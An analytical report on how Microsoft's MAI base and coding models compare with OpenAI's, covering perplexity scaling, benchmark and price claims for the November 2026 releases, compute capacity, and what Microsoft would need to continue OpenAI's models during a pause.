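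A slight difference in score could still mean a large difference in compute. We can estimate how large from Microsoft's scaling curve for the previous generation. With the invented values used there, an α of 0.1 and an irreducible error of 0.5, more compute could remove up to 0.319 of MAI-Base-2's error. Lowering the score by 0.01 would take (0.319 / 0.309)^10, or about 1.4, times as much compute, and lowering it by 0.03 would take about 2.7 times as much.

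If Spud scored better than MAI-Base-2, Microsoft's efficiency advantage would be smaller than the fourfold one Suleyman claimed to his staff. With a gap of 0.01, Microsoft would have to spend 1.4 times as much to match Spud, and OpenAI's run would then be about 2.9 times as expensive as Microsoft's. With a gap of 0.03, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The true values for OpenAI's evaluation text could make the extra spending needed to close a given gap larger or smaller.

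By November, Spud was no longer OpenAI's best base model. On the same assumptions, Microsoft could get from 0.819 to 0.79 with about 2.6 times as much compute and no new ideas. That is a smaller improvement than the one from MAI-Base-1 to MAI-Base-2. If MAI-Base-3 improved by as much as MAI-Base-2 did, it would reach about 0.78, somewhere near OpenAI's newest released models, unless those are already well below 0.8. OpenAI would probably have better models by then unless it paused development.

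### Gains that the measure misses

Pachocki accepts that log-perplexity does not track performance on particular tasks and misses the gains from teaching a model to reason. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, makes the second point more strongly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

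The table compares MAI-Base-2 with several of OpenAI's models. The capability figures are scores on an index called AECI, on which higher is better. They come from Anthropic's comparison, as oaoage reports it. A dash means that comparison has no figure for the model.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
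| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | – |
| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.8 | – |

Ranking these models by log-perplexity alone would put some of them in the wrong order. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but o3, which OpenAI trained to reason, scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal log-perplexity and scored 130, 133 and 140.

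In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov 2026), Vladimir Ivanov and colleagues tried to measure how much progress the middle column leaves out. They estimated that among reasoning models with public weights whose base models predict equally well, capability rises over time at 52 percent of the speed of the best open models overall, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. On that estimate, about half of recent progress came from work outside pre-training. The result was much the same whether they measured perplexity on code, web text or other material, so it is less of a concern that OpenAI's test covers only code. They are unsure whether the result holds for closed models such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

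Kaplan also objects that a developer can manipulate the score. As oaoage summarises the objection, changes to the training set-or evaluation format can change the score. For instance, a model's error usually drops near the end of a training run, when the developer makes the updates smaller. A company could report the score from before or after that drop, whichever suited it.

Kaplan was writing about a limit that companies would promise not to cross, which would tempt them to make a strong model look weak. Microsoft had the opposite temptation in November because it wanted to look close to OpenAI. It could, for example, have favoured code in the last part of training. There is no sign that it did, and a company planning to build products on the model would gain little from training it for one test.

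*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, raises a more theoretical objection. It proves that if a model of the usual type predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that the model gets wrong but to which it still gives a very low perplexity. Perplexity can therefore favor a model whose confidence is misplaced. The existence of such sequences is a good reason not to choose between two models on a handful of examples. It is a weaker objection to an average over a large body of code that people wrote for use, because each confident mistake there raises the average sharply.

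The score is still a useful measure of pre-training. Kaplan accepts that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. The score also gives Microsoft the direct comparison with OpenAI that the published tests of MAI-Base-1 lacked.

Pre-training is also the stage where OpenAI's finished models would help Microsoft least. Microsoft has now done it about as well as OpenAI did one generation earlier. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 from a base model that scored about 0.9. If Microsoft's next reasoning model falls short of GPT-5.2, a weak base model is unlikely to be the reason.

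## How Microsoft's finished models compare, and whose models its products use

In November 2026, Microsoft AI's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1, from June, as its general reasoning model, although the company had since finished a much stronger base model. Most of its newer releases are specialized models. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft launched seven models, which it promoted mainly as cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same tasks.

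### From a base model to a working agent

Suppose a function in a billing program crashes when it tries to average an empty list, and a programmer asks an AI agent to fix it. The agent could add one line that returns zero for an empty list, but another part of the program may take an average of zero to mean that a customer owes nothing. A good agent checks everywhere the function is used, notices this problem, chooses a different fix and runs the tests. A base model may know how to do each step. Post-training teaches it to take the steps in a sensible order and to continue until the program works.

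Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would complete a hundred-step task in about 37 percent of attempts, and one that gets 99.5 percent right would complete it in about 61 percent. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed, but developers have to train that ability too.

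The result also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what information it receives. In July, Suleyman and Gallot's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (2026) announced a security model that runs in MDASH, a harness that coordinates several agents to find and repair software flaws. The system leaves its hardest tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026) reports that it succeeded on 95.95 percent of CyberGym, a test of finding real vulnerabilities, compared with 83.6 percent for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft was comparing a system designed for this work with models that mostly worked alone, so the gap is weak evidence of how the models themselves compare, though it does show how much a developer can gain after pre-training.

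### The seven models of November 2026

Three of the seven models write or inspect code, which makes them the most relevant to AI research. The table lists the claims from Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

| Model | Compared with | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 98 percent of the coding quality at about 40 percent of the price |
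| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96 percent of the performance at 5 percent of the price |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Equal performance at 65 percent of the price |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Equal performance at 20 percent of the price |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Better results on CyberGymE2E at under 2 percent of the cost per task |

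The others include MAI Image 2.7, MAI Realtime 1 for spoken conversation and MAI Decision 1.1, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) also lists transcription. Even if these are good products, they have little bearing on whether Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work.

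It is unclear which base models Microsoft used for the November releases. CBINEWS reports that Microsoft built July's security model on MAI-Thinking-1, which means it used MAI-Base-1. The two coding models probably don't use MAI-Base-2 either. They came out about a month after Microsoft announced that MAI-Base-2's pre-training had ended, and MAI-Thinking-1 seems to have taken about two months to go from that point to release. MAI Cyber 2 Flash is even less likely to use MAI-Base-2, because its list price of 10 cents per million input tokens would be very low for a model with 80 billion active parameters. If this is right, MAI-Base-2, Microsoft's best base model, has not yet appeared in a product.

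### What "98 percent of the coding quality" means

Microsoft calculated the 98 percent by dividing one average by another, and it rounded its percentages down. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the scores from MSBench, Microsoft's own test suite. MAI Code 2 passed 63.2 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 64.1 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 65.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the average covers four tests with very different results.

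| Test (percent passed) | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 |

MAI Code 2 beat Opus on two tests and lost on two. On SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov uses to measure complex work across a whole code repository, MAI Code 2 scored 14.4 points lower and solved three tasks for every four that Opus solved. A programmer who mostly needs help with that kind of work would not get 96 percent of Opus's performance.

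The loss on FrontierCode is smaller. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the agent gets a short task description and the project's general guidelines, and has to infer what the maintainers want. The code is then graded for quality using rubrics. The repairs are smaller than those in DeepSWE but harder for agents. In the billing program, the agent would have to stop the crash with a repair that the program's maintainers would accept.

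All the models worked through GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, without subagents (extra agents that take over part of a task). Using Copilot may have favoured Microsoft's models. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), the company trained the June predecessor of MAI Code 2 specifically for the Copilot harness. It probably did the same with MAI Code 2. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might do better in their own companies' coding tools. The test is still the right one for customers who use Copilot anyway.

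Microsoft can also, evidently, close a large gap quickly when it trains for a particular kind of work. MAI-Thinking-1, which had no specific training for command-line tasks, scored 46.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in June. Five months later, MAI Code 2 scored 84.6 percent on version 2.1. The versions and settings differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but an increase of almost 39 points is too large to come from settings alone.

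TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Microsoft says its new coding models are not yet tuned for fundamental scientific research or very long agentic tasks. Models would need both abilities to help a laboratory develop the next generation.

### The price after the promotion ends

MAI Code 2 cost 30.9 cents per task in Microsoft's tests, compared with 76.1 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.31 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to 吴's *微软编程 AI 模型* (2026). Microsoft calculated the MAI Code 2 figure using a half-price promotion that Aleinikov reports will last until 17 May 2027.

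At the normal price, MAI Code 2 would cost about 62 cents for the same task. That is still a tenth of the cost of Opus, but 81 percent of the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol, up from 40 percent. Saving 19 percent is a much weaker reason to accept a slightly less capable model.

The change matters even more for MAI Code 2 Flash. During the promotion, it costs 5.2 cents per task, or 65 percent as much as GPT-6 Luna. At twice the price, it would cost 30 percent more than Luna. Customers might still choose it for its quality, which Microsoft's launch claim understated. 吴 reports that it averaged 61.0 percent on three of the four tests (excluding FrontierCode), against 55.1 for Luna and 53.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. MAI Code 2 averaged 67.0 on the same three tests, at about six times the cost.

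These are prices to customers, so Microsoft may save more or less when it uses the models in its own products. OpenAI could also cut its prices before May.

### The comparison with GPT-6 Astra

The claim for MAI Cyber 2 Flash sounds the most impressive because it compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) reports that Microsoft's model succeeded on 92.3 percent of the tasks in CyberGym-E2E and the larger rival, evidently Astra, on 91.5 percent. Microsoft had removed 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. On the remaining 813, the difference was six or seven tasks. Chance could move either score by almost two percentage points, so the two models were about level.

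Microsoft also ran the rival with half the reasoning budget, which limits how much text a model may write while it works on a problem. The prices are consistent with this. Microsoft's model costs exactly a hundredth as much per token, so a cost per task of just under 2 percent of the rival's would mean it used almost twice as many tokens. Microsoft therefore compared a cheap model that reasoned for longer with an expensive one that it had restricted. This is a sensible way to find the cheapest system for scanning code, but it doesn't show how well Astra would do with the same budget.

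CyberGym-E2E also covers only part of what Astra can do in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, where a model must find a way in by itself and then carry out many connected steps. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on this network, so it is unknown whether any Microsoft model could do it. A model that excels at finding flaws in code might still fail, because breaking into a network also requires planning, exploring and recovering from failed attempts.

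### Evidence from outside Microsoft

Almost all the figures for the November models come from Microsoft. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, had not yet added MAI Code 2 to its index when Aleinikov reviewed the model on 19 November. TrustList found no outside test either. Aleinikov's review makes independent judgements but relies on Microsoft's scores.

Some of the other evidence involves outsiders, though Microsoft selected or paid for it. In a blind comparison with 258 raters, 64 percent preferred web interfaces built by MAI Code 2 to those built by GPT-6.1 Sol. Such results depend heavily on the choice of prompts and tasks, as Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) points out about a similar comparison in June between MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude.

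Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* also quotes satisfied customers. One, a developer of automated-driving software, fine-tuned MAI Code 2 Flash on its own past repairs. In cases where leading models' repairs had needed human rework, the fine-tuned model produced ready-to-use repairs 44 percent of the time. This is useful evidence that fine-tuning works, but the customer left out the cases that the leading models had handled well, and the fine-tuned model might have failed in many of those.

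Even good independent scores on repairing code would leave open whether a model can build a complete product. Mercor (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, asked eight leading models to build copies of existing products from an empty workspace. In an established program, an agent can follow how earlier programmers handled matters such as time zones and errors, but when it starts from nothing, it has to work these out from the specification. Mercor concluded that tests based on existing code may overstate how reliably models can build a complete product.

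No outside measurement compares a current Microsoft model with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best. The indirect evidence suggests Microsoft is well behind in general ability. MAI-Thinking-1 already trailed GPT-5.4 in June, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and leading results in science, professional work and the use of computers and browsers. Microsoft has not released a model designed to do all of this. Microsoft is much closer in everyday programming, perhaps only slightly behind GPT-6.1 Sol, if its own tests are a good guide.

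### Whose models run Microsoft's products

Microsoft now combines its own models with other developers' models in most of its AI products. The table lists the models in use or announced for four of these products and gives dates for older information.

| Product | Microsoft's models | Other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, for programmers | MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both of which ran in its command-line tool for Microsoft's tests |
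| Microsoft 365, for office work | MAI Work Flash | An adapted GPT model in Excel (November 2025) |
| Foundry, where developers buy access to models | MAI Decision 1.1, and a limited preview of MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| MDASH, for software security | MAI Cyber 2 Flash, from mid-December 2026 | GPT-5.4 for the hardest tenth of queries (July 2026) |

The least publicised model may affect the most people. TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026) reports that Microsoft further optimised the model to make MAI Work Flash, which serves Microsoft 365 products and Fabric IQ, part of its data-analysis platform. Even free users of GitHub Copilot can choose MAI Code 2 Flash, while MAI Code 2 requires a paid plan. Microsoft had already added the June coding model to Copilot's automatic model picker.

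A list of models does not show how many requests each one handles. MAI Work Flash could handle most requests in Microsoft 365 or only a few simple kinds. Still, it is fairly clear that Microsoft has generally moved frequent, routine work to its own models first and kept OpenAI's and Anthropic's available for the rest.

### Why Microsoft still uses other companies' models

Microsoft probably keeps using these models for difficult work because its own are not good enough, though some of its products are stronger evidence for this than others.

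Foundry is the weakest evidence for it, because Microsoft earns money there by selling whatever models customers want. Tech Times notes that Microsoft competes with its own catalogue by selling Claude next to MAI models. Microsoft would have good reason to sell rivals' models even if its own were the best, since many customers have already built software around Claude or GPT.

In GitHub Copilot, customers can choose models too. If many programmers kept choosing Claude Opus 5.5 at ten or twenty times the cost per task, that would be good evidence that they find it better at something important. But some may be used to it, or their employer may pay, so usage figures for difficult tasks would be better evidence than the fact that Copilot offers it.

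MDASH is better evidence because Microsoft, not the customer, chose which model handled each query. Microsoft had developed the system to cut costs, yet it still sent the hardest tenth of queries to a more expensive OpenAI model. The simplest explanation is that its own model was worse at them. That was in July, and Microsoft is about to replace its model with MAI Cyber 2 Flash. If the new model also takes over the hardest queries, the gap in this field has probably closed.

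Price and contracts also explain more of Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models than of Anthropic's. Microsoft pays no royalties for OpenAI's models, so replacing one in a working product would save only the difference in running costs, and engineers would have to test and adjust the product again. The published terms do not require Microsoft to use OpenAI's models in its products, but its large stake in OpenAI gives it little reason to replace them quickly. Microsoft has announced no comparable licence for Claude, so when it uses Claude in a product, the reason is more likely to be Claude's capabilities or customer demand.

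### A strategy built on cost

Microsoft has said openly that its released models are meant for particular tasks. In July, Microsoft AI argued that most companies do not need a leading general model for every task, and that a model tuned for one product can match or beat one for far less money. In *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, Smith (2026) describes the November launch similarly, as a bet that programming teams need affordable models for particular tasks and software that sends each task to a suitable one.

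This is a reasonable approach for a business whose customers pay for billions of small requests. It also gives Microsoft's researchers practice, because training a coding agent requires much of the same reinforcement learning as training a more general one. But to lead the field, a company has to build models that can do things no existing model can, often at a high cost per task and before it knows whether customers will pay. Microsoft has so far released models that do more cheaply what existing models can already do. In its November launch, it compared its general-purpose coding model with GPT-6.1 Sol, and made comparisons with Astra only in one specialised field.

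## What Microsoft would need to carry OpenAI's models forward

If OpenAI stopped work, Microsoft could keep serving its last model, fine-tune it, continue its reinforcement learning, distil it into an MAI model, or train a successor from scratch. Microsoft already serves and fine-tunes OpenAI's models. The other three options are harder, and Microsoft has done that work only with its own models. To do it with OpenAI's, Microsoft might need data and methods that OpenAI does not have to share.

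| Task | What Microsoft has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Serve OpenAI's last model | Weights, inference code, chips, years of practice | Files for models that OpenAI trained elsewhere or kept internal |
| Fine-tune it | Fine-tuning code, examples from its own products | Very little |
| Continue its reinforcement learning | Its own training software, millions of tasks, experienced staff | Harder tasks, OpenAI's graders and intermediate checkpoints |
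| Distil it into an MAI model | The teacher's weights, a strong base model | Clear permission, and a policy that allows it |
| Train a successor from scratch | Its own data, software and two finished base models | OpenAI's data and research methods, experience with the largest runs |

### Serving and fine-tuning

Serving a model takes weights, inference code, chips and engineers, and Microsoft has all of these for the OpenAI models it already offers in Azure. It can do some of this work without Nvidia's chips. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said its own Maia 200 chip was supporting both OpenAI's models and MAI models.

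OpenAI does not publish the size of its models. If the last one has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights would total a terabyte and fit in the memory of about six GB200 chips. Microsoft would need many copies of the model to serve millions of people. It would also need engineers to block new ways of tricking the model and connect it to newer tools.

Fine-tuning the whole model takes more memory. For each parameter, the training program typically stores the weight, the direction in which to change it and some running averages, about 16 bytes in all. The total is 16 terabytes, which would take roughly 90 chips to hold, still very few for Microsoft.

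The examples can come from Microsoft's own products. On the July call, Nadella advised customers to keep a model's outputs and the records of its work outside the model, so that they can switch models or train their own, and said that Microsoft builds its Copilot products this way. If customers' contracts allow it, Microsoft could collect thousands of repairs that programmers accepted and train OpenAI's model on them. The model would get better at working in the billing program from the earlier example, but probably not at problems unlike any it was trained on.

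### Continuing the reinforcement learning

To improve OpenAI's last model further, Microsoft would give it new tasks, grade its attempts and adjust its weights. Microsoft's team has built a system for this and used it to train MAI-Thinking-1 for thousands of steps. The team also has the large collection of tasks it built for that model.

Microsoft's team dropped the problems that were too easy for its own model, but many of the remaining ones may be too easy for a stronger model. If a model passes a task 99 percent of the time, all 128 answers in a group will pass in about 28 percent of cases (0.99¹²⁸), and the model then learns nothing from that group.

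Microsoft would therefore need harder tasks. It might ask the model to redesign how the billing program handles missing payments, with tests that only a good redesign would pass. Such tasks are slow and expensive to make. OpenAI must have a large collection, but the published terms don't clearly give Microsoft a right to it.

Each further gain also takes more training effort, and Microsoft would be starting after OpenAI had made the easiest ones. Microsoft AI describes the gains from its reinforcement learning as log-linear, meaning that the score rises with the logarithm of the training effort. Suppose each tenfold increase in total effort adds 10 points. If OpenAI stopped after one unit of effort, Microsoft would need nine more units for the next 10 points and another 90 for the 10 after that. Training on new kinds of tasks could, however, bring quicker gains at first.

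It is also uncertain which software Microsoft could use. If OpenAI's reinforcement learning system counts as research IP, Microsoft might have to adapt its own system to a network it did not design. It would know the architecture, but small mismatches can still matter a lot. Rounding differences, for example, destabilised Microsoft's early runs. I think the adaptation would take months but would not stop Microsoft.

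### Distilling OpenAI's model into an MAI model

Microsoft could distil an OpenAI model more thoroughly than an outsider could. A customer usually gets only the text of an answer. With the weights, Microsoft can record the probability the model gives to every possible token, along with the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers.

Suppose the OpenAI model, as the teacher, is completing the line "return total /". It gives "count" a probability of 0.7, "len" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. From the text alone, the student would see only the token the teacher happened to pick. The probabilities also show that the other option is reasonable. The training program then reduces the difference between the two models, which researchers usually measure as

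D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. If the student gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, D is about 0.25. D is zero when the two models agree. The comparison is easiest when both models split text into the same tokens. MAI-Base-1 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so Microsoft would have little to convert if OpenAI's last model uses it too.

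The main obstacle is Microsoft's own policy against distilling other companies' models. Microsoft's experience somewhat weakens its argument that distilled models are harder to improve. After its training runs collapsed, the team restarted from a base model trained to imitate answers from an earlier version of Microsoft's model, and reinforcement learning then continued successfully. This shows that imitation doesn't rule out later progress, though imitating another company's model might still cause problems.

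The policy also has a commercial purpose. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to trusted partners. Microsoft would presumably need OpenAI's consent to license the weights of a model distilled from OpenAI's models.

Distillation mostly brings a student model closer to its teacher model. It could help Microsoft reach the point where OpenAI stopped, but going further would take reinforcement learning or a better base model.

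### Training a successor

Microsoft does not need OpenAI's weights to train a successor from scratch. It pre-trained MAI-Base-2 in August and September 2026. Suleyman told staff that the model beats the one behind GPT-5.6, but Ehsan notes that this claim rests on private tests. Microsoft has not yet shown that it can turn such a base model into a leading general agent.

OpenAI's research methods would help Microsoft most, because they would save it from repeating expensive experiments. A record of failed experiments might be worth as much as the final recipe.

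### OpenAI's line or Microsoft's own

Microsoft could put most of its effort into OpenAI's last model, or it could focus on its own MAI models and use OpenAI's as an aid. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that the October agreement had created a "best-of-both environment", in which Microsoft could pursue superintelligence itself and still work closely with OpenAI. During a pause, the two efforts would compete for the same researchers and chips.

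Continuing to develop OpenAI's models would probably give Microsoft better results in the first months. GPT-6.2 Astra is well ahead of anything Microsoft has released, and even modest further training could make it better at some tasks. But the base model would stay the same, and each further gain would be harder to achieve. The compute thresholds would apply if Microsoft were aiming at AGI, and the licence would still end in 2032.

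Microsoft's MAI models start out behind OpenAI's, but Microsoft can keep replacing their base model. It probably finished pre-training MAI-Base-1 around April 2026 and MAI-Base-2 about five or six months later. At that pace, it could train two more during a year-long pause. Its researchers also know their own software and why they designed it that way.

The risk of using OpenAI's models for this work depends on what they are used for. If Astra finds a bug in Microsoft's training software, OpenAI would have a weak case that the resulting MAI model contains its IP. The case would be stronger if Astra wrote the practice problems or graded the answers, and strongest if the MAI model learned to reproduce Astra's answers. The help that would save Microsoft the most time is also the most likely to make the thresholds apply.

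Microsoft's no-distillation policy avoids this problem but slows its progress. Microsoft could relax the policy for only some models. The thresholds apply to models built towards AGI, so it might distil OpenAI's last model into a cheap assistant for Excel while keeping OpenAI's IP out of its main models. For a pause of more than about a year, the MAI line looks like the better investment, since a lasting lead would require new base models anyway.

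### The chips Microsoft has for its own training

Suleyman said in the June 2026 interview *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* that since October 2025 he had been building clusters large enough to train frontier models. The largest run Microsoft AI has described used 16,000 GB200 chips. Microsoft has also built the much larger Fairwater data centres, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, which OpenAI and Microsoft's own teams share. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the Fairwater design offered about ten times the training capacity used for GPT-5.

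Microsoft's own training uses only a small part of its computing power. A GB200 chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so the MAI-Base-2 cluster drew about 32 megawatts. Microsoft added about 30 times that much capacity, a gigawatt, in the spring quarter of 2026. It expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

A much larger run would also fit within the capacity Microsoft added that quarter. Suppose a successor to OpenAI's models needed 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. At the speed Microsoft achieved with MAI-Base-2, about 280,000 chips could train it in 90 days, using about 560 megawatts, more than half of the added capacity. This comparison makes the run look easier than it would be, because the new capacity includes ordinary processors, and the chips for one run need very fast connections between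 them. A laboratory also uses a great deal of computing power for experiments and reinforcement learning.

Still, Microsoft seems limited less by its supply of chips than by its reluctance to keep them from customers. Herrera (2026) writes in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that the company has struggled to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models. In October 2025, Nadella had already defended turning some business away. In remarks quoted in CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, he said Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run.

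Microsoft's own chips could ease the shortage. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft will install several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main system for running models in its own products. Engineers have questioned the efficiency figure Microsoft advertises, but even if the chips are only as good as Nvidia's, they would free Nvidia chips for training. Maia chips might also generate answers during reinforcement learning, a step that uses most of the chips in such a run. The team would then have to control the rounding differences between the two makes of chip.

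### How much a pause would free

OpenAI is probably the largest single user of Azure. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of signed orders at the end of 2025, or about $281 billion.

Microsoft's figures for June 2026 give a minimum for the later amount. The backlog had grown 84 percent in a year to $678 billion, so it was about $368 billion a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, it had grown only 25 percent. Even if none of the earlier backlog came from OpenAI, other customers' orders would have grown to about $461 billion, leaving at least $217 billion for OpenAI.

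These orders cover several years, so they don't show how many chips OpenAI uses today. Revenue gives a better idea. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, while dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) puts Azure's total revenue at $33.2 billion. OpenAI accounted for at most about 30 percent of Azure revenue, and somewhat less if we exclude its revenue-share payments. Its share of the AI chips could be higher, because Azure also earns revenue from ordinary storage and computing.

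A pause in development would free only part of this capacity, because OpenAI would still need chips to serve ChatGPT and its business customers. OpenAI has not published how it divides its Azure capacity between serving and research. If it kept selling its existing models, demand for them might grow.

Microsoft might not get the idle research chips back either. According to Herrera, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power by May 2033, even if it doesn't use what it pays for. If OpenAI's contract has a similar clause, OpenAI could keep the chips and use them for safety research or to make its products faster. It might prefer to give them back to save money, but it would have to negotiate that with Microsoft.

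Other customers would also want any computing capacity Microsoft recovered. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that demand still exceeded supply and that the company quickly sold any capacity it gained. She called Azure's infrastructure "pretty fungible", so chips that ran OpenAI's models could run Anthropic's or Microsoft's instead. She also said Microsoft could slow its chip purchases if demand fell. A pause that reduced OpenAI's payments might therefore lead Microsoft to build less instead of giving its researchers more capacity. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes how much of Microsoft's AI revenue would be at risk.

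Microsoft would have no access to some of OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, Foley reports, and it also uses Google's and Oracle's data centres. In early 2026 it still told investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion" of its financing and computing power, according to The Standard. But a pause would leave a lot of computing power idle at Microsoft's competitors, which could use it to train their own models or rent it to other laboratories.

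### The crisis of November 2023

Microsoft has had to plan once before to continue OpenAI's work without OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Microsoft learned of it minutes before the public. That day, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella said that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" for its plans.

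Within three days, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft with colleagues to lead a new research team. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. A news report reposted by Lifeboat said Nadella was also open to Altman returning to OpenAI, as long as Microsoft was never surprised like that again.

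Nadella told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow. He said Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data, and the rights "to continue the innovation", not just to serve the product. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO says "It wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow"* later stated the claim more bluntly than the interview transcript does.

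Nadella was partly right. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft could have kept serving them. But Microsoft's contract barred it from pursuing AGI, which limited how far it could "continue the innovation". His claim that Microsoft had the people is also hard to reconcile with his effort to hire OpenAI's staff. He said he didn't want the team to splinter, which suggests he thought the team itself was worth keeping together.

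OpenAI reinstated Altman a few days later, and the new team at Microsoft never started work. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers were willing to move together at short notice and that Microsoft was ready to pay for them. But it is not evidence that they could have worked as fast at Microsoft, where they would have needed to rebuild their organisation and perhaps some of their software.

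A pause now would probably unite OpenAI's staff less than Altman's firing did in 2023, when they had a popular leader to follow and a common grievance against the board. If Altman himself ordered the pause, many might support it and stay. Those who disagreed could go to Microsoft, but also to Anthropic, Google or a new company. OpenAI has also grown from several hundred employees to thousands.

Microsoft also needs OpenAI's staff less than it did in 2023, when it had no large language model team that could replace OpenAI's. As of 2026, it has trained two strong base models and is legally allowed to pursue AGI. A few dozen people who know how OpenAI trains its agents might now be more useful than hundreds of general researchers. But Microsoft's position on rights and computing power has weakened, since it no longer has an exclusive licence and OpenAI no longer depends on Azure alone.

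### How far methods travel without their authors

People who have trained a large model know a lot that they never wrote down, such as which warning signs to ignore. If this tacit knowledge matters a great deal, Microsoft could struggle to use OpenAI's code well even with full access to it.

Methods still often spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, so DeepSeek may not have discovered the method fully independently. But Microsoft's team later trained MAI-Thinking-1 to reason without distilling another model, starting from DeepSeek's published GRPO method.

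Microsoft also had to do a lot of work to make borrowed methods reliable. Its early reinforcement learning runs collapsed until the team added its own controls. The design of the base model is another example. In a mixture of experts, the router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, so developers add a correction to spread them out. Microsoft AI found that comparisons of these corrections could give different results depending on whether overloaded experts could drop tokens. It also found that the choice of correction mattered much less than whether the program counted tokens across the whole batch or only within small parts of it.

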